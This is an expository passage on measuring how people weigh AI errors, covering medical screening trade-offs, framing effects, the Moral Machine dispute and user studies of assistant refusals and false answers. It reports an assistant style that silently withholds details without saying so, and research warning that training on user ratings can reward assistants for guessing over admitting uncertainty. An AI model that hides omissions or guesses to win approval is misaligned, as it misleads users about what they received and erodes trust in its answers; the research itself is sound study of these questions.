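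*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications*, a longer account of the same study, reports that the researchers drew the test pairs at random from a circle of possible confusion matrices, which allows a rough comparison with simpler rules. In about half of such pairs, one system has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, and almost any rule gets those right. If a perfectly consistent person thought a miss was seven times as bad as a false alarm, the equal-cost rule would match about 80% of their choices, or 12 out of 15, and a rule of always choosing fewer misses would match about 95%. The recovered rules matched 13.6 out of 15 on average. This suggests that they captured something about the participants, but this kind of test can hardly distinguish a ratio of 7 from a ratio of 30. Pairs that force a trade-off between misses and false alarms would have been more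 informative.

The participants were not typical laypeople. All were 25 to 28 years old and were in graduate school or had finished it. Half claimed no knowledge of machine learning, but according to the longer account, everyone had some experience with machine learning or biomedical research. So we don't know how the method would work with older people or with people who have no graduate education or research experience.

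The study is more useful for what it revealed about the display:

- After a few rounds, people stopped looking at the bar charts and used only the flow charts. Some then looked only at the misses and false alarms, so a display could show just these.
- Scaling the numbers to 100 patients made some pairs look identical in one kind of error. Larger totals, such as 10,000, avoid this.
- Participants who knew some machine learning confused "labelled as high risk" with the patient's true condition. "Predicted" is clearer.
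- People wanted to see what share of the cancer patients each system missed, as well as the number.
- They also wanted to know what each mistake would mean for a patient, including the expense, the distress and the side effects of treatment. Some said the stage of the cancer would have changed their answers.

For a driving survey, the last point would mean describing the hard braking that follows a false alarm, and whether anyone is close behind.

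### People who will not trade

Metric elicitation assumes that a person would accept only so many false alarms to prevent one more miss. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, looked for this limit in bowel cancer screening. They asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between a standard scan and an enhanced one. The enhanced scan would find one more cancer among 5,000 people, but the number of extra false positives varied from question to question, up to 4,250. A false positive meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in about 1 case in 500.

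The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer. Patients went much further than professionals, with a median of 4,250 against 1,250. A quarter of all participants would not trade at any level on offer. For polyps, growths that may become cancerous, the median was only 6 false positives. (Boone and colleagues seem to have counted these among everyone screened. Only people without polyps can have a false positive, so the figure should be 4.5.)

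A refusal to trade may reflect a conviction or a misunderstanding. Boone and colleagues tested this by showing the slides about harms again to anyone who accepted the worst scan. About a third of those who had refused to trade then did so. The rest still refused, so they presumably meant it.

These people were older and had less schooling than those who traded, so it would be wrong to discard their answers. Boone and colleagues kept their answers and recorded their limit as higher than any level offered. This works with a median, which doesn't depend on how much higher the limit is, but an average would require an actual number. Among patients, though, the median was the highest level offered, so the true figure could be larger.

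The difference between cancers and polyps also shows how much a study's design can affect an exchange rate. The enhanced scan improved detection by ten percentage points in both cases, which meant finding 1 more cancer but 125 more polyps per 5,000 people. If participants had ignored these counts and accepted the same percentage of false positives in both cases, their exchange rate for cancers would still have been 125 times as high. A researcher can check whether participants are ignoring the counts by varying how common the condition is while keeping the percentages the same.

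Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, found more reluctance to trade benefits against harms. They asked 1,018 adults in the UK to choose nine times between two screening programmes and no screening. For each programme, they gave the numbers of cancers prevented, deaths prevented, overdiagnoses, false positives and false negatives. About two thirds mostly wanted screening whatever its benefits and harms. The researchers' model predicted that this group would prefer a programme with only harms to no screening, with a probability of at least 76% in one sample and 92% in the other. About a quarter of respondents weighed benefits against harms.

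These respondents may have valued screening for reasons not reflected in the numbers, such as reassurance. They may also have misunderstood the question. Dennison and colleagues removed three true-or-false questions that checked understanding from an early version because people found them intimidating and dropped out. The survey had no other check on understanding. Most respondents also called the task difficult, including 80% of the sample recruited through a healthcare research platform and 63% of the general sample.

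Judging by the published weights, one false negative in this survey counted about as much as ten or twelve false positives, far fewer than Boone and colleagues' 2,250. The two figures measure different things, because Dennison and colleagues listed deaths separately, so a false negative stood only for the remaining harm. The car survey has the same problem. If a question lists the number of people injured separately from the number of missed pedestrians, respondents will probably count most of the harm under injuries and see a miss as fairly harmless.

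### People who fit none of the rules

Other people do make trade-offs, but not by any rule the researcher has thought of. One of Ali and colleagues' participants tried to keep missed cancers low, but "not when very large number of false positives were there". This sounds more like a limit on false positives than a fixed ratio between the two errors, but the halving procedure would still turn it into a single ratio.

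Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) encountered this problem in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* when they asked which errors an algorithm should make equally often for different groups. Participants saw ten imaginary defendants or patients, what was actually true of each person, and the predictions of two algorithms with equal overall accuracy. They then chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory.

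The software compared each person's choices with four rules:

- Each group should receive the same share of positive predictions, such as "will reoffend". This rule is called demographic parity.
- Each group should have the same share of wrong predictions.
- Positive predictions should be wrong equally often in each group.
- The algorithm should overlook the same share of real cases in each group.

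After each answer, the software picked the pair that would best distinguish between the remaining rules. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough to identify a rule, compared with at least 600 random ones.

Demographic parity fitted the choices of 80 of the 100 participants who judged predictions of crime and 73 of the 100 who judged predictions of skin cancer. Of the four rules, it is the only one that ignores whether the predictions are right. It is also the easiest to see in a picture of ten people, so some participants may have chosen it for that reason. To test this, the researchers gave 20 people per scenario a version that displayed the figures for all four rules. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of the 20 for crime, but only 9 of the 20 for cancer.

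In a follow-up with 50 people, Srivastava and colleagues left out demographic parity and offered five rules about errors instead. Half of the participants now fitted none of the rules with a likelihood above 80% in the crime scenario, and 52% fitted none in the cancer scenario. If the researchers had run only this version and assigned everyone to the nearest rule, they might have reported that the public was divided over which errors to equalise, even though many of these people may not have been thinking about errors.

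Srivastava and colleagues also asked participants to explain each choice. One participant, whose choices fitted no rule, mentioned overlooked cases at one point and accuracy within groups at another. Such participants may be changing their minds as they go or may care about several things at once, so it is worth reading their explanations before treating their answers as noise.

Adaptive questions can make the problem worse, because each question depends on what the software has inferred so far. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose moral preferences changed after the first few questions, people who followed a different kind of rule from the one the software assumed, and people who answered inconsistently. When someone's preferences changed drastically and the cases had many features, adaptive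 questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. They also had no advantage when the assumed rule was very wrong, but they did help when people made mistakes mostly on close calls. The simulations don't show how often real people behave in each of these ways, but mixing some random questions into an adaptive survey is an easy precaution.

### Using several forms together

The car survey's 30 costs become 29 ratios when one cost is used as the unit. At seven questions per ratio, this makes 203 comparisons, far more than one person will answer carefully. A researcher could use ratings or best-worst scaling to find the four or five confusions people care about most, and ask for choices only about those. Different respondents could answer about different confusions.

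After respondents make their choices, the researcher can tell them what their answers imply. Clara would learn that she seems willing to accept about 18 false alarms to prevent one miss, and she would see her camera's errors, as in a practice round. She could then say whether the number sounds right and whether the camera is good enough. If she replies that she would accept a thousand false alarms, it would be worth repeating the first question and then asking what she imagined a false alarm to be.

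## How wording and presentation change the answer

Clara, who chose between pairs of cameras in the previous section, might choose differently if the researcher described the same cameras in other words. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people's answers change because the same facts are presented differently. If the effect is large, an error cost depends partly on how the researcher worded the question.

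### The same facts in other words

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* gives its wording. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes to fight it. Under the first, "200 people will be saved". The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. The programmes are the same in both versions, but people typically choose the certain result when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

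Surveys about AI errors are more likely to involve attribute framing, which describes a single property in a positive or a negative way. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, gives the example of a job advertised as having 85% satisfied employees or 15% dissatisfied ones. A camera that detects 90% of pedestrians misses 10%, so anyone who writes a question about it has to choose one frame or give both figures.

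A change in answers is a framing effect only if both versions contain the same information. If one version adds that a lorry is close behind the car, respondents have a new reason to dislike false alarms and should change their answers. A researcher can check this by asking whether a careful reader of either version could work out everything in the other. Even the disease problem barely meets this standard, because readers of the first version have to infer that the other 400 people die.

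### One trade-off in four wordings

Cameras A and B from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose every respondent first reads that 100 of every 1,000 image patches show a pedestrian, and then sees one of these descriptions:

| Wording | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | Right on 90% of pedestrians and 96.7% of empty patches | Right on 98% of pedestrians and 83.3% of empty patches |
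| Share wrong | Wrong on 10% of pedestrians and 3.3% of empty patches | Wrong on 2% of pedestrians and 16.7% of empty patches |
| Counts per 1,000 | 10 misses and 30 false alarms | 2 misses and 150 false alarms |
| Named victim | Overlooks 10 pedestrians, including Maria, whom the car hits, and raises 30 false alarms | Finds Maria, overlooks 2 other pedestrians and raises 150 false alarms |

The first three wordings contain the same information, but each makes a different comparison easy. In the shares correct, camera B gains 8 percentage points on pedestrians and loses about 13 on empty patches. In the shares wrong, it has a fifth of the misses and five times the false alarms, which looks like an even trade. Only the counts show directly that B avoids 8 misses but adds 120 false alarms, or 15 for each miss avoided. Respondents have to judge this ratio, so the counts are the best of the three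 for finding out how they weigh the two errors.

The fourth wording adds information, because an overlooked pedestrian does not always get hurt. It also names a victim of the miss but gives only a number for the false alarms. A fairer version would include Tom, who hurts his neck when the car brakes for a shadow, and would give the number of errors of each kind that injure someone. To find out whether the name itself matters, the researcher could replace "Maria" with "one pedestrian" for half of the respondents.

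### Equal percentages, unequal counts

The opening sentence about 100 patches in 1,000 gives the base rate, which is how common pedestrians are among everything the camera examines. Without it, percentages can badly mislead. Suppose a camera is wrong on 5% of pedestrians and on 5% of empty patches. In 10,000 patches it would make these errors:

| Patches with a pedestrian | Misses | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
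|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 5 | 495 | 16% |

A respondent who hears "5% of each" may imagine the situation in the first row. In the last row, the camera raises 99 false alarms for every pedestrian it misses, and most of its detections are false.

The base rate can also change which choice is sensible. Clara considers a miss 18 times as bad as a false alarm, so she prefers camera B when it adds 15 false alarms for each miss it avoids. If only 1% of patches show a pedestrian, the same percentages mean that B avoids 8 misses in 10,000 patches and adds 1,320 false alarms, or 165 for each miss avoided. Clara should now choose A. Her values haven't changed and nobody has misled her, but the situation is different. If a survey gives only percentages, its author cannot tell which situation each respondent had in mind. The survey should state a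 base rate, preferably one measured on real drives.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Experiments on how people use an AI's advice have compared positive and negative descriptions of its reliability, with mixed results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 university students play doctors. The students classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 pictures and was wrong on 10. One group had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third had read nothing about its accuracy. The students then classified more pictures without the AI. These are the average error rates on the type of picture that the AI got wrong:

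| What students read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors protected people better than emphasising accuracy. The averages differ in that direction, but the direct comparison does not support the conclusion. In the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without information (p = 0.022), but the difference between the two wordings was far from significant (p = 0.997).

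A rough estimate from the published averages and spreads puts the gap of 7 percentage points between the two wordings, over all the AI-assisted pictures, at about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small. The plausible range runs from an 18-point advantage for the "20% wrong" wording to a 4-point disadvantage. An experiment would need about 300 people per wording for a good chance of detecting an effect this size, and these groups had 64 and 52. The wording may well matter a little, but this experiment can't establish it.

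Whether people are told an AI's error rate may matter more than how it is worded. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Kim and Song in which people were told that an AI had "80% accuracy", told that it had a "20% error rate", or given no information. People trusted the AI less when given either figure than when given none, and the researchers found no difference between the two wordings. However, Lacson and colleagues found that describing a diagnostic aid as 80% correct or 20% incorrect did influence how people used it.

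Neither wording included the most useful fact, which was that the AI was wrong on every picture with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right on all the others. A student who knew this could have ignored its advice on those pictures and accepted the rest. Likewise, people told only that a camera is 95% accurate overall would not know that it misses most people in dark clothes at night.

Sánchez Olszewski also found no effect of framing. He asked 750 people to act as recruiters and decide which job candidates to interview, with an AI's prediction shown beside each candidate's grades and work experience. One group saw the prediction as a probability of success, another as a probability of failure, and a third saw both. The framing did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, either among all participants (p = 0.31) or among the 360 who passed both attention checks (p = 0.60).

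His explanation is that the other facts about the candidates drew attention away from the frame. The way he measured the effect may be another reason. If reading about "success" makes recruiters more generous to everyone, they will agree with the AI more often about candidates it favours and less often about candidates it doesn't, so the two changes partly cancel. Comparing how many candidates each group invited would have been a more sensitive test.

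These experiments measured how far people follow an AI, so they don't show how much a frame would change an error cost. The effect could be larger in a cost survey. Sánchez Olszewski notes that earlier studies with clear framing effects gave people little information, such as only a basketball player's percentage of shots scored or missed. Someone judging a camera from two percentages has similarly little to go on.

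### The options on offer

The list of possible answers can also frame a question, because it suggests what there is to decide. This was the main dispute about the Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) showed each user 13 crashes, each with two possible outcomes, and asked which outcome was preferable. The scenarios varied nine features, including the age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected who was spared. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Users also preferred to spare women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

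The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save, gave users no option to say that features such as gender should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether adding such an option changed the answers of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which of two groups a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved the women. Of those with the third option, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

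Awad, Dsouza and colleagues made three points in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. First, every crash varied at least two features, so users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided based on another feature. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results.

Their second point was about wording. The first two options stated that the car would "kill" someone, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Awad and colleagues suggested that one could just as validly describe the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had run another study in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording.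 For gender, 92.6% still chose equality, but 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

The rewording probably caused part of that drop, but the second study also used a different online panel, so the change of respondents may explain some of it. The word "indiscriminately" is not neutral, because it can suggest that the car kills more people than it has to.

Awad and colleagues presented previously unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who, after choosing whom to save in crash scenarios, set a slider for each feature, with the middle meaning no preference. Most still favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over those who were not. For sex and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. The result for social status was surprising, because users had favoured high-status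 people in the crash scenarios but chose equal treatment on the slider.

Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own earlier choices, which may have kept the final answers close to that estimate. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern among users who had moved the relevant slider. This reduces the concern, but some of those users may have moved it only part of the way to the answer they would have given from a neutral starting point.

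The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if a forced choice shows only which way someone leans. A person may want cars to ignore sex and still spare the women when they must choose. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* points out that leaning towards sparing a child does not tell a designer how to weigh a 10% chance of killing the child against a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. The designer would need to know whether the child's death is more than five times as bad.

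A survey that asks whether a camera should be more sensitive to children or to adults has the same problem. Most people would presumably say children, and a researcher might conclude that the public wants a lower threshold for them. But the result could be very different if respondents could also choose the same threshold for everyone. Offering that option to a random half of them would show how much the conclusion depends on it.

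### What counts as the normal thing to do

People may also prefer an option because it looks like the default. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, a self-driving car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either could lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants knew how likely each collision was and others did not.

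People's preferences varied considerably with the probabilities of a collision when they knew them, and less when they didn't. Many seemed to regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when swerving had a lower expected loss. According to a short and loosely worded summary by the transport website Mobility Lab, about 70% preferred staying in the lane when they did not know how likely the car was to hit a bystander if it swerved. When staying was the more dangerous choice, 66% wanted a self-driving car to swerve.

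In the second experiment, the car had already hit someone. The outcome affected participants' opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying in the lane. So a survey taken after a widely reported crash might find larger changes in opinion about unusual manoeuvres than about emergency braking.

A preference for defaults could also affect a camera survey. If one setting is labeled "current setting", the researcher should give that label to the other setting for half of the respondents. Otherwise nobody can tell whether people prefer the balance of errors or just the familiar option. A false alarm may also seem more tolerable when described as "the car brakes to be safe" than as "the car sees a person who isn't there". Both descriptions can be true, so respondents should get them together.

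### How an assistant declines

So far only the description of an error has varied. A designer can also change how the error itself appears to the person it affects, which may change how bad it is. Refusals by language assistants are an example. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied refusals made for safety reasons.

Each of their 480 American participants rated eight exchanges. Participants saw a neutral request together with a motive for making it. They might want classic jokes for a light-hearted book, for example, or jokes that they could use to offend people. The assistant then either answered fully or declined in one of four ways:

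- It refused directly, with a reply such as "I can't answer that."
- It refused and gave the reason.
- It refused but offered information on a safer, related topic.
- It partly complied, giving general information without the useful details and without saying that it was holding anything back.

Participants rated all four responses lower than a full answer. Direct refusals got the worst ratings, particularly for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the assistant again. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings by less than half as much as direct refusals did. Explanations and offers of other information fell in between, and explanations scored slightly better of the two, especially on transparency.

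The way an assistant refuses can change the threshold for refusing. Suppose that helping with a dangerous request is 9 times as bad as a needless direct refusal. By the first section's formula, the assistant should refuse when the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a gentler refusal is only half as bad for an innocent user, the ratio becomes 18 and the threshold falls to 1/19, or about 5%. The assistant should then refuse more often, even though people think helping with a dangerous request is just as bad as before. If a survey asks how bad "a refusal" is without showing one, respondents may imagine different kinds of refusal.

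However, the ratings measure users' reactions on seven-point scales, not the harm each error causes. Halving a drop in satisfaction may not halve the harm of going without an answer. Participants also reacted better to full answers when their assigned motive was malicious, so their satisfaction doesn't show how much harm a dangerous answer could do to other people.

The responses being compared also differ in content as well as wording, since an explanation adds a reason and partial compliance adds some information. Partial compliance may also do well because users fail to notice that they have been refused. Someone who asks which medicines are dangerous together and gets a pleasant paragraph about taking care with medicines may leave satisfied without having learned the answer. Users in any survey will rate an error as minor if they can't see it, so researchers should tell respondents what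 the assistant left out before asking how serious the omission was.

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher could give everyone the same refusal with the same reason and vary only the tone, keeping the refusal rate fixed. The same design would work for refusals due to uncertainty. The researcher would also be wise to ask participants what the assistant should do before showing them what it did. Zheng and colleagues found that the type of response strongly predicted what people considered ethically appropriate, even after accounting for motive.

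### Testing whether a cost depends on the wording

A researcher can measure these effects by randomly assigning each respondent one of several wordings with the same information. The assignment should be separate within each group the survey compares, so that passengers and pedestrians see every wording equally often. Suppose this produces the following (invented) answers to how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm:

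| | Share correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 12 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 60 |

Changing the wording multiplies the answer by about 3, compared with only about 1.6 for changing the group, so the researcher should treat the answer as unsettled. It may still be fair to report that pedestrians are more cautious than passengers, because that holds under both wordings. But the threshold could be anywhere from 1.6% to 7.7%, so no single number from the table is ready for use in a car.

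The comparison should use the ratio between the two costs, because a wording that raises both in the same proportion doesn't change the camera system's decisions. In the survey by Chan and colleagues, everyone in a given role saw the same wording, so we can't tell whether a different wording would have changed the cost of mistaking a human for road by more than the sixfold difference between the roles.

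Chance can produce a gap between wordings too, so the researcher should run the same shuffling test on the wordings as on the groups, again keeping each person's answers together. Finding no gap in a small survey doesn't show that the wording is harmless, as the wide range in Vicente and Matute's experiment illustrates. If the groups agree almost perfectly, even a trivial wording effect will be larger than the difference between them. The researcher can then run the camera with the costs from each wording to see whether any labels change.

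The Moral Machine shows how the test can separate firm answers from doubtful ones. Male and female users differed by only about 6 percentage points in how strongly they favoured sparing women, but when Bigman and Gray added the option of equal treatment, a large majority for women became near-unanimity for treating both sexes equally. The preference for women is therefore unsettled by this test. The preference for saving more lives held up in the crash scenarios, on the sliders and with the extra option. The result for age is less clear, because respondents favoured the young in the crash scenarios and on the sliders, yet about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment when first given that option.

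## Comparing what people say with what they choose

People may give the same answer however a question is worded and still act differently. For example, someone can say that a language assistant should admit when it doesn't know something, then rate it poorly for doing so. Researchers call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their choices, ratings or use imply they want a revealed preference. The two are easier to compare for assistants than for cars, because one person can rate many answers in a sitting, but researchers can't have respondents drive with twenty different settings of a pedestrian detector.

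### What people ask of an assistant

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed open-ended survey answers, two to five sentences long, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries told an AI how to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and nobody asked for an untruthful assistant. Friendliness and support came next with 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness with 22% each.

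Some people also said what the assistant should do when it is unsure. One wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up". These requests fell under prudence, a broader category that also covered asking the user questions and considering other viewpoints. Prudence applied to 18% of the answers.

The 49% is approximate because two people who independently sorted a tenth of the answers had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Respondents also meant different things by truth. Some wanted claims with sources or the consensus of experts, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts they thought other people were suppressing. The half who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted, since the question recorded only what came to mind first. The answers also predate the analysis. They come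 from PRISM, a public collection of survey answers and conversations with AI systems that researchers gathered in late 2023.

### How people rate false answers and refusals

If people want truth and dislike invented answers, they should prefer an honest refusal to a falsehood. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how satisfied people are with each. In February 2026, the researchers recruited 599 adults in the United States and showed each one 18 questions on everyday subjects such as health, law and finance, with one reply to each question. The replies came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers had instructed to write both a correct and a false answer to every question. All the refusals were due to uncertainty, not safety.

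One group saw 9 correct and 9 false answers. Two groups saw 8 of each and 2 refusals, and another two saw 7 of each and 4 refusals. Within each pair of groups, one got a bare refusal and the other got a reason as well, either that the assistant had found too little information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and did the same for the accuracy of the answers:

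| Reply | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| False answer | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 of 18 replies | 1.9 | Not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 of 18 replies | 1.4 | Not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | Not asked |

Scores depended more on whether the system answered than on whether its answer was correct. False answers scored 0.7 to 0.8 points below correct ones but 1.1 to 1.8 points above refusals, depending on the group.

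Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. It raised satisfaction with the refusal by 0.68 points when there were 2 among the 18 replies, but by only 0.18 when there were 4, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Explanations also softened safety refusals in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but participants there did not face increasing numbers of refusals. Even when refusals were rare and came with a reason, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was lower than in the group without refusals (3.21 versus 3.38), though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

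Yet participants did not think worse of an assistant that refused. In a final questionnaire, they rated it on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful, and whether they would use it again. The group without refusals gave an average score only 0.09 points higher than the others on a five-point scale, and the plausible range for the difference included zero. A company would therefore conclude that refusals drive users away if it looked only at ratings of single replies, but might think users hardly notice them if it looked only at the final questionnaire.

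People with a strong need for definite answers, measured with six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain," were an exception. They rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a weak need for definite answers.

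### Did people prefer a falsehood?

Nahar and colleagues conclude that users may prefer an answer to a refusal even when the answer is incorrect. This goes slightly beyond their data, because nobody told participants which answers were false. Participants rated the accuracy of false answers 3.1 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale. If someone is fairly satisfied with an answer they think is probably right, that doesn't show they prefer a falsehood to honesty.

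The average could also combine two different reactions. Suppose half of the readers believe a false answer and give it a 4 for satisfaction, while the other half notice the error and give it a 2. The average is 3, as in the experiment, but the readers who noticed the error like the answer about as little as a refusal with a reason. Nahar and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could test this by taking only the false answers that a participant rated 1 or 2 for accuracy and comparing their satisfaction scores with the same person's scores for refusals.

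Satisfaction also differs from approval. A customer whose chemist has run out of a medicine leaves dissatisfied, but would hardly have preferred to be sold the wrong one. Participants' answers at the end of the experiment fit this distinction. On average, they were neutral about whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.03). Of nine statements about refusals, the one with the highest average (4.12) was that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information. The published list marks that item as reverse-coded, so a high number could mean that people disagreed with it. That seems unlikely, because it would mean that a large majority thought it more ethical to risk a falsehood.

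### Refusals that do not improve the answers

The experiment also left out the main benefit of refusing. An assistant with a working threshold declines the questions it would probably get wrong, so a larger share of its remaining answers are correct. In the experiment, refusals replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers, and half of the remaining answers were false in all five groups.

Participants did not rate the answers of refusing assistants as more accurate, and the researchers take this to mean that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of good judgement. But those answers were no more accurate than the others, so the participants were right. It is still unknown whether people would notice an assistant that refused selectively.

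They might not reward it even if they did. In the group without refusals, correct answers scored 3.78 and false ones 2.97. Suppose the assistant had replaced two of the nine false answers with refusals that gave a reason, at 1.91 each. Average satisfaction would then have fallen by

2 × (2.97 − 1.91) / 18 ≈ 0.12 points,

although the assistant would have made two fewer mistakes and lost no correct answers.

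These ratings reward guessing under the first section's scoring rule. If a refusal scores zero, a correct answer scores about 1.9 points of satisfaction and a false one still scores about 1.1, so an assistant set to maximise the ratings should never decline to answer. Developers use people's ratings and choices to train assistants, and Nahar and colleagues warn that such training could teach assistants to guess.

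### Two samples cannot show a gap

The people who asked for truthfulness were an international sample in 2023, while the people who rated refusals were Americans in 2026. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show that any one person asks for the truth and then rewards falsehoods, let alone that half of people do.

Nearly everyone disliked refusals that gave no reason. These averaged about 1.23 on a scale whose lowest rating was 1, so at least three quarters of the ratings must have been 1. This rules out the simplest explanation in which everyone is consistent, where people who want the truth rate refusals well and people who want a quick answer rate them badly. Presumably many people who care about truth also disliked these refusals, though they might have disliked an error even more if they had spotted it.

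An earlier experiment came closer to a proper comparison by telling people which answer was false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 71 American online workers each saw five pairs of replies from ChatGPT 3.5 about events too recent for it to know. One reply admitted not knowing and the other gave false information. The workers preferred the false reply in about 70% of cases. In a second version, 80 people had to check a sentence from the reply they chose and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still preferred the false reply in 68% of cases. Yet when asked how important it was that ChatGPT provide only accurate information, the two groups gave average ratings of 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5.

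This looks like a real gap, but the results are shaky. A table that breaks the first experiment down by gender reverses the labels used in the text, listing 247 choices for the honest reply instead of the false one. The rest of the paper agrees with the text, so the table is probably wrong. In the second version, people with a bachelor's degree chose the false reply 76% of the time, compared with 16% for those with a graduate degree and 10% for those who had only finished school. This pattern is hard to explain and could come from careless answers or an error in the data.

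Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also offered people a choice between ordinary replies and replies with the true sentences in bold and the false ones crossed out in grey. About 60% preferred the ordinary version. Participants commented that the marked version was better for checking facts but that the ordinary one looked neater, so their choices partly reflected their opinion of the layout.

### Following the same people from survey to ratings

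Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people said they valued with how they later rated answers. The study used 1,396 of the PRISM participants. They first rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, on sliders from 0 to 100, and then started about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 scored answers from 21 models. Newer models have since replaced all 21.

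The sliders show again how much a stated preference depends on the form of the question. Only about half of the PRISM participants had mentioned truthfulness in their own words, but the average importance of "factual and informative" answers was 88.7 out of 100. Helpfulness scored 89.6 and fluency 86.8. Participants rated nearly everything as important, so the researchers compared each slider with the same person's average to see what that person valued more than other things.

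Suppose Ana says that facts matter far more to her than creativity, and Bo says the opposite. If they act on these priorities, an answer that contains more facts than its rivals should gain more points from Ana than from Bo. Chen and colleagues estimated this extra gain for each of the seven qualities. It is how many more points, out of 100, go with a one-standard-deviation increase in a quality when the person's stated priority for that quality is one standard deviation higher. Zero means that a person's stated priority for a quality doesn't predict how much more they favor answers that have it.

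To find out how much of each quality an answer contained, the researchers wrote a program that measured features of its text:

| What people rated as important | What the program measured |
|---|---|
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words |
| Safe | Phrases that express caution |
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity in meaning to the user's message |
| Several viewpoints | Phrases that introduce a viewpoint |
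| Creative and inspiring | Variety of vocabulary |
| Well written and coherent | Absence of defects such as repetition or a broken-off ending |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the user's description of themselves |

The average extra gain was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true gain could well be zero. On this evidence, people's stated priorities hardly predicted what they rewarded.

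The researchers then tried another measure of the same qualities, based on how factual, safe, creative and so on participants had judged their favourite first answer to be after each conversation. They used these judgements to build a profile of each of the 21 models, showing how strong other people found it on each quality. They built the profiles from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so nobody's own judgements could produce a match. With this measure, the average extra gain was 0.93 points, which was clearly different from zero. People who said they cared especially about a quality did give higher scores to models that others saw as strong on it.

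General quality doesn't fully explain this result. The average gain was close to zero (−0.06) when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as the importance of safety with a model's reputation for creativity. After they removed what the seven profiles had in common, a smaller but still clear gain of 0.29 remained.

### Why the measure decides whether a gap appears

Both tests used the same people, sliders and scores, and differed only in how the researchers measured the qualities that people had named. So before asking why people don't do what they say, we have to check whether the researcher and the respondent mean the same thing by those qualities.

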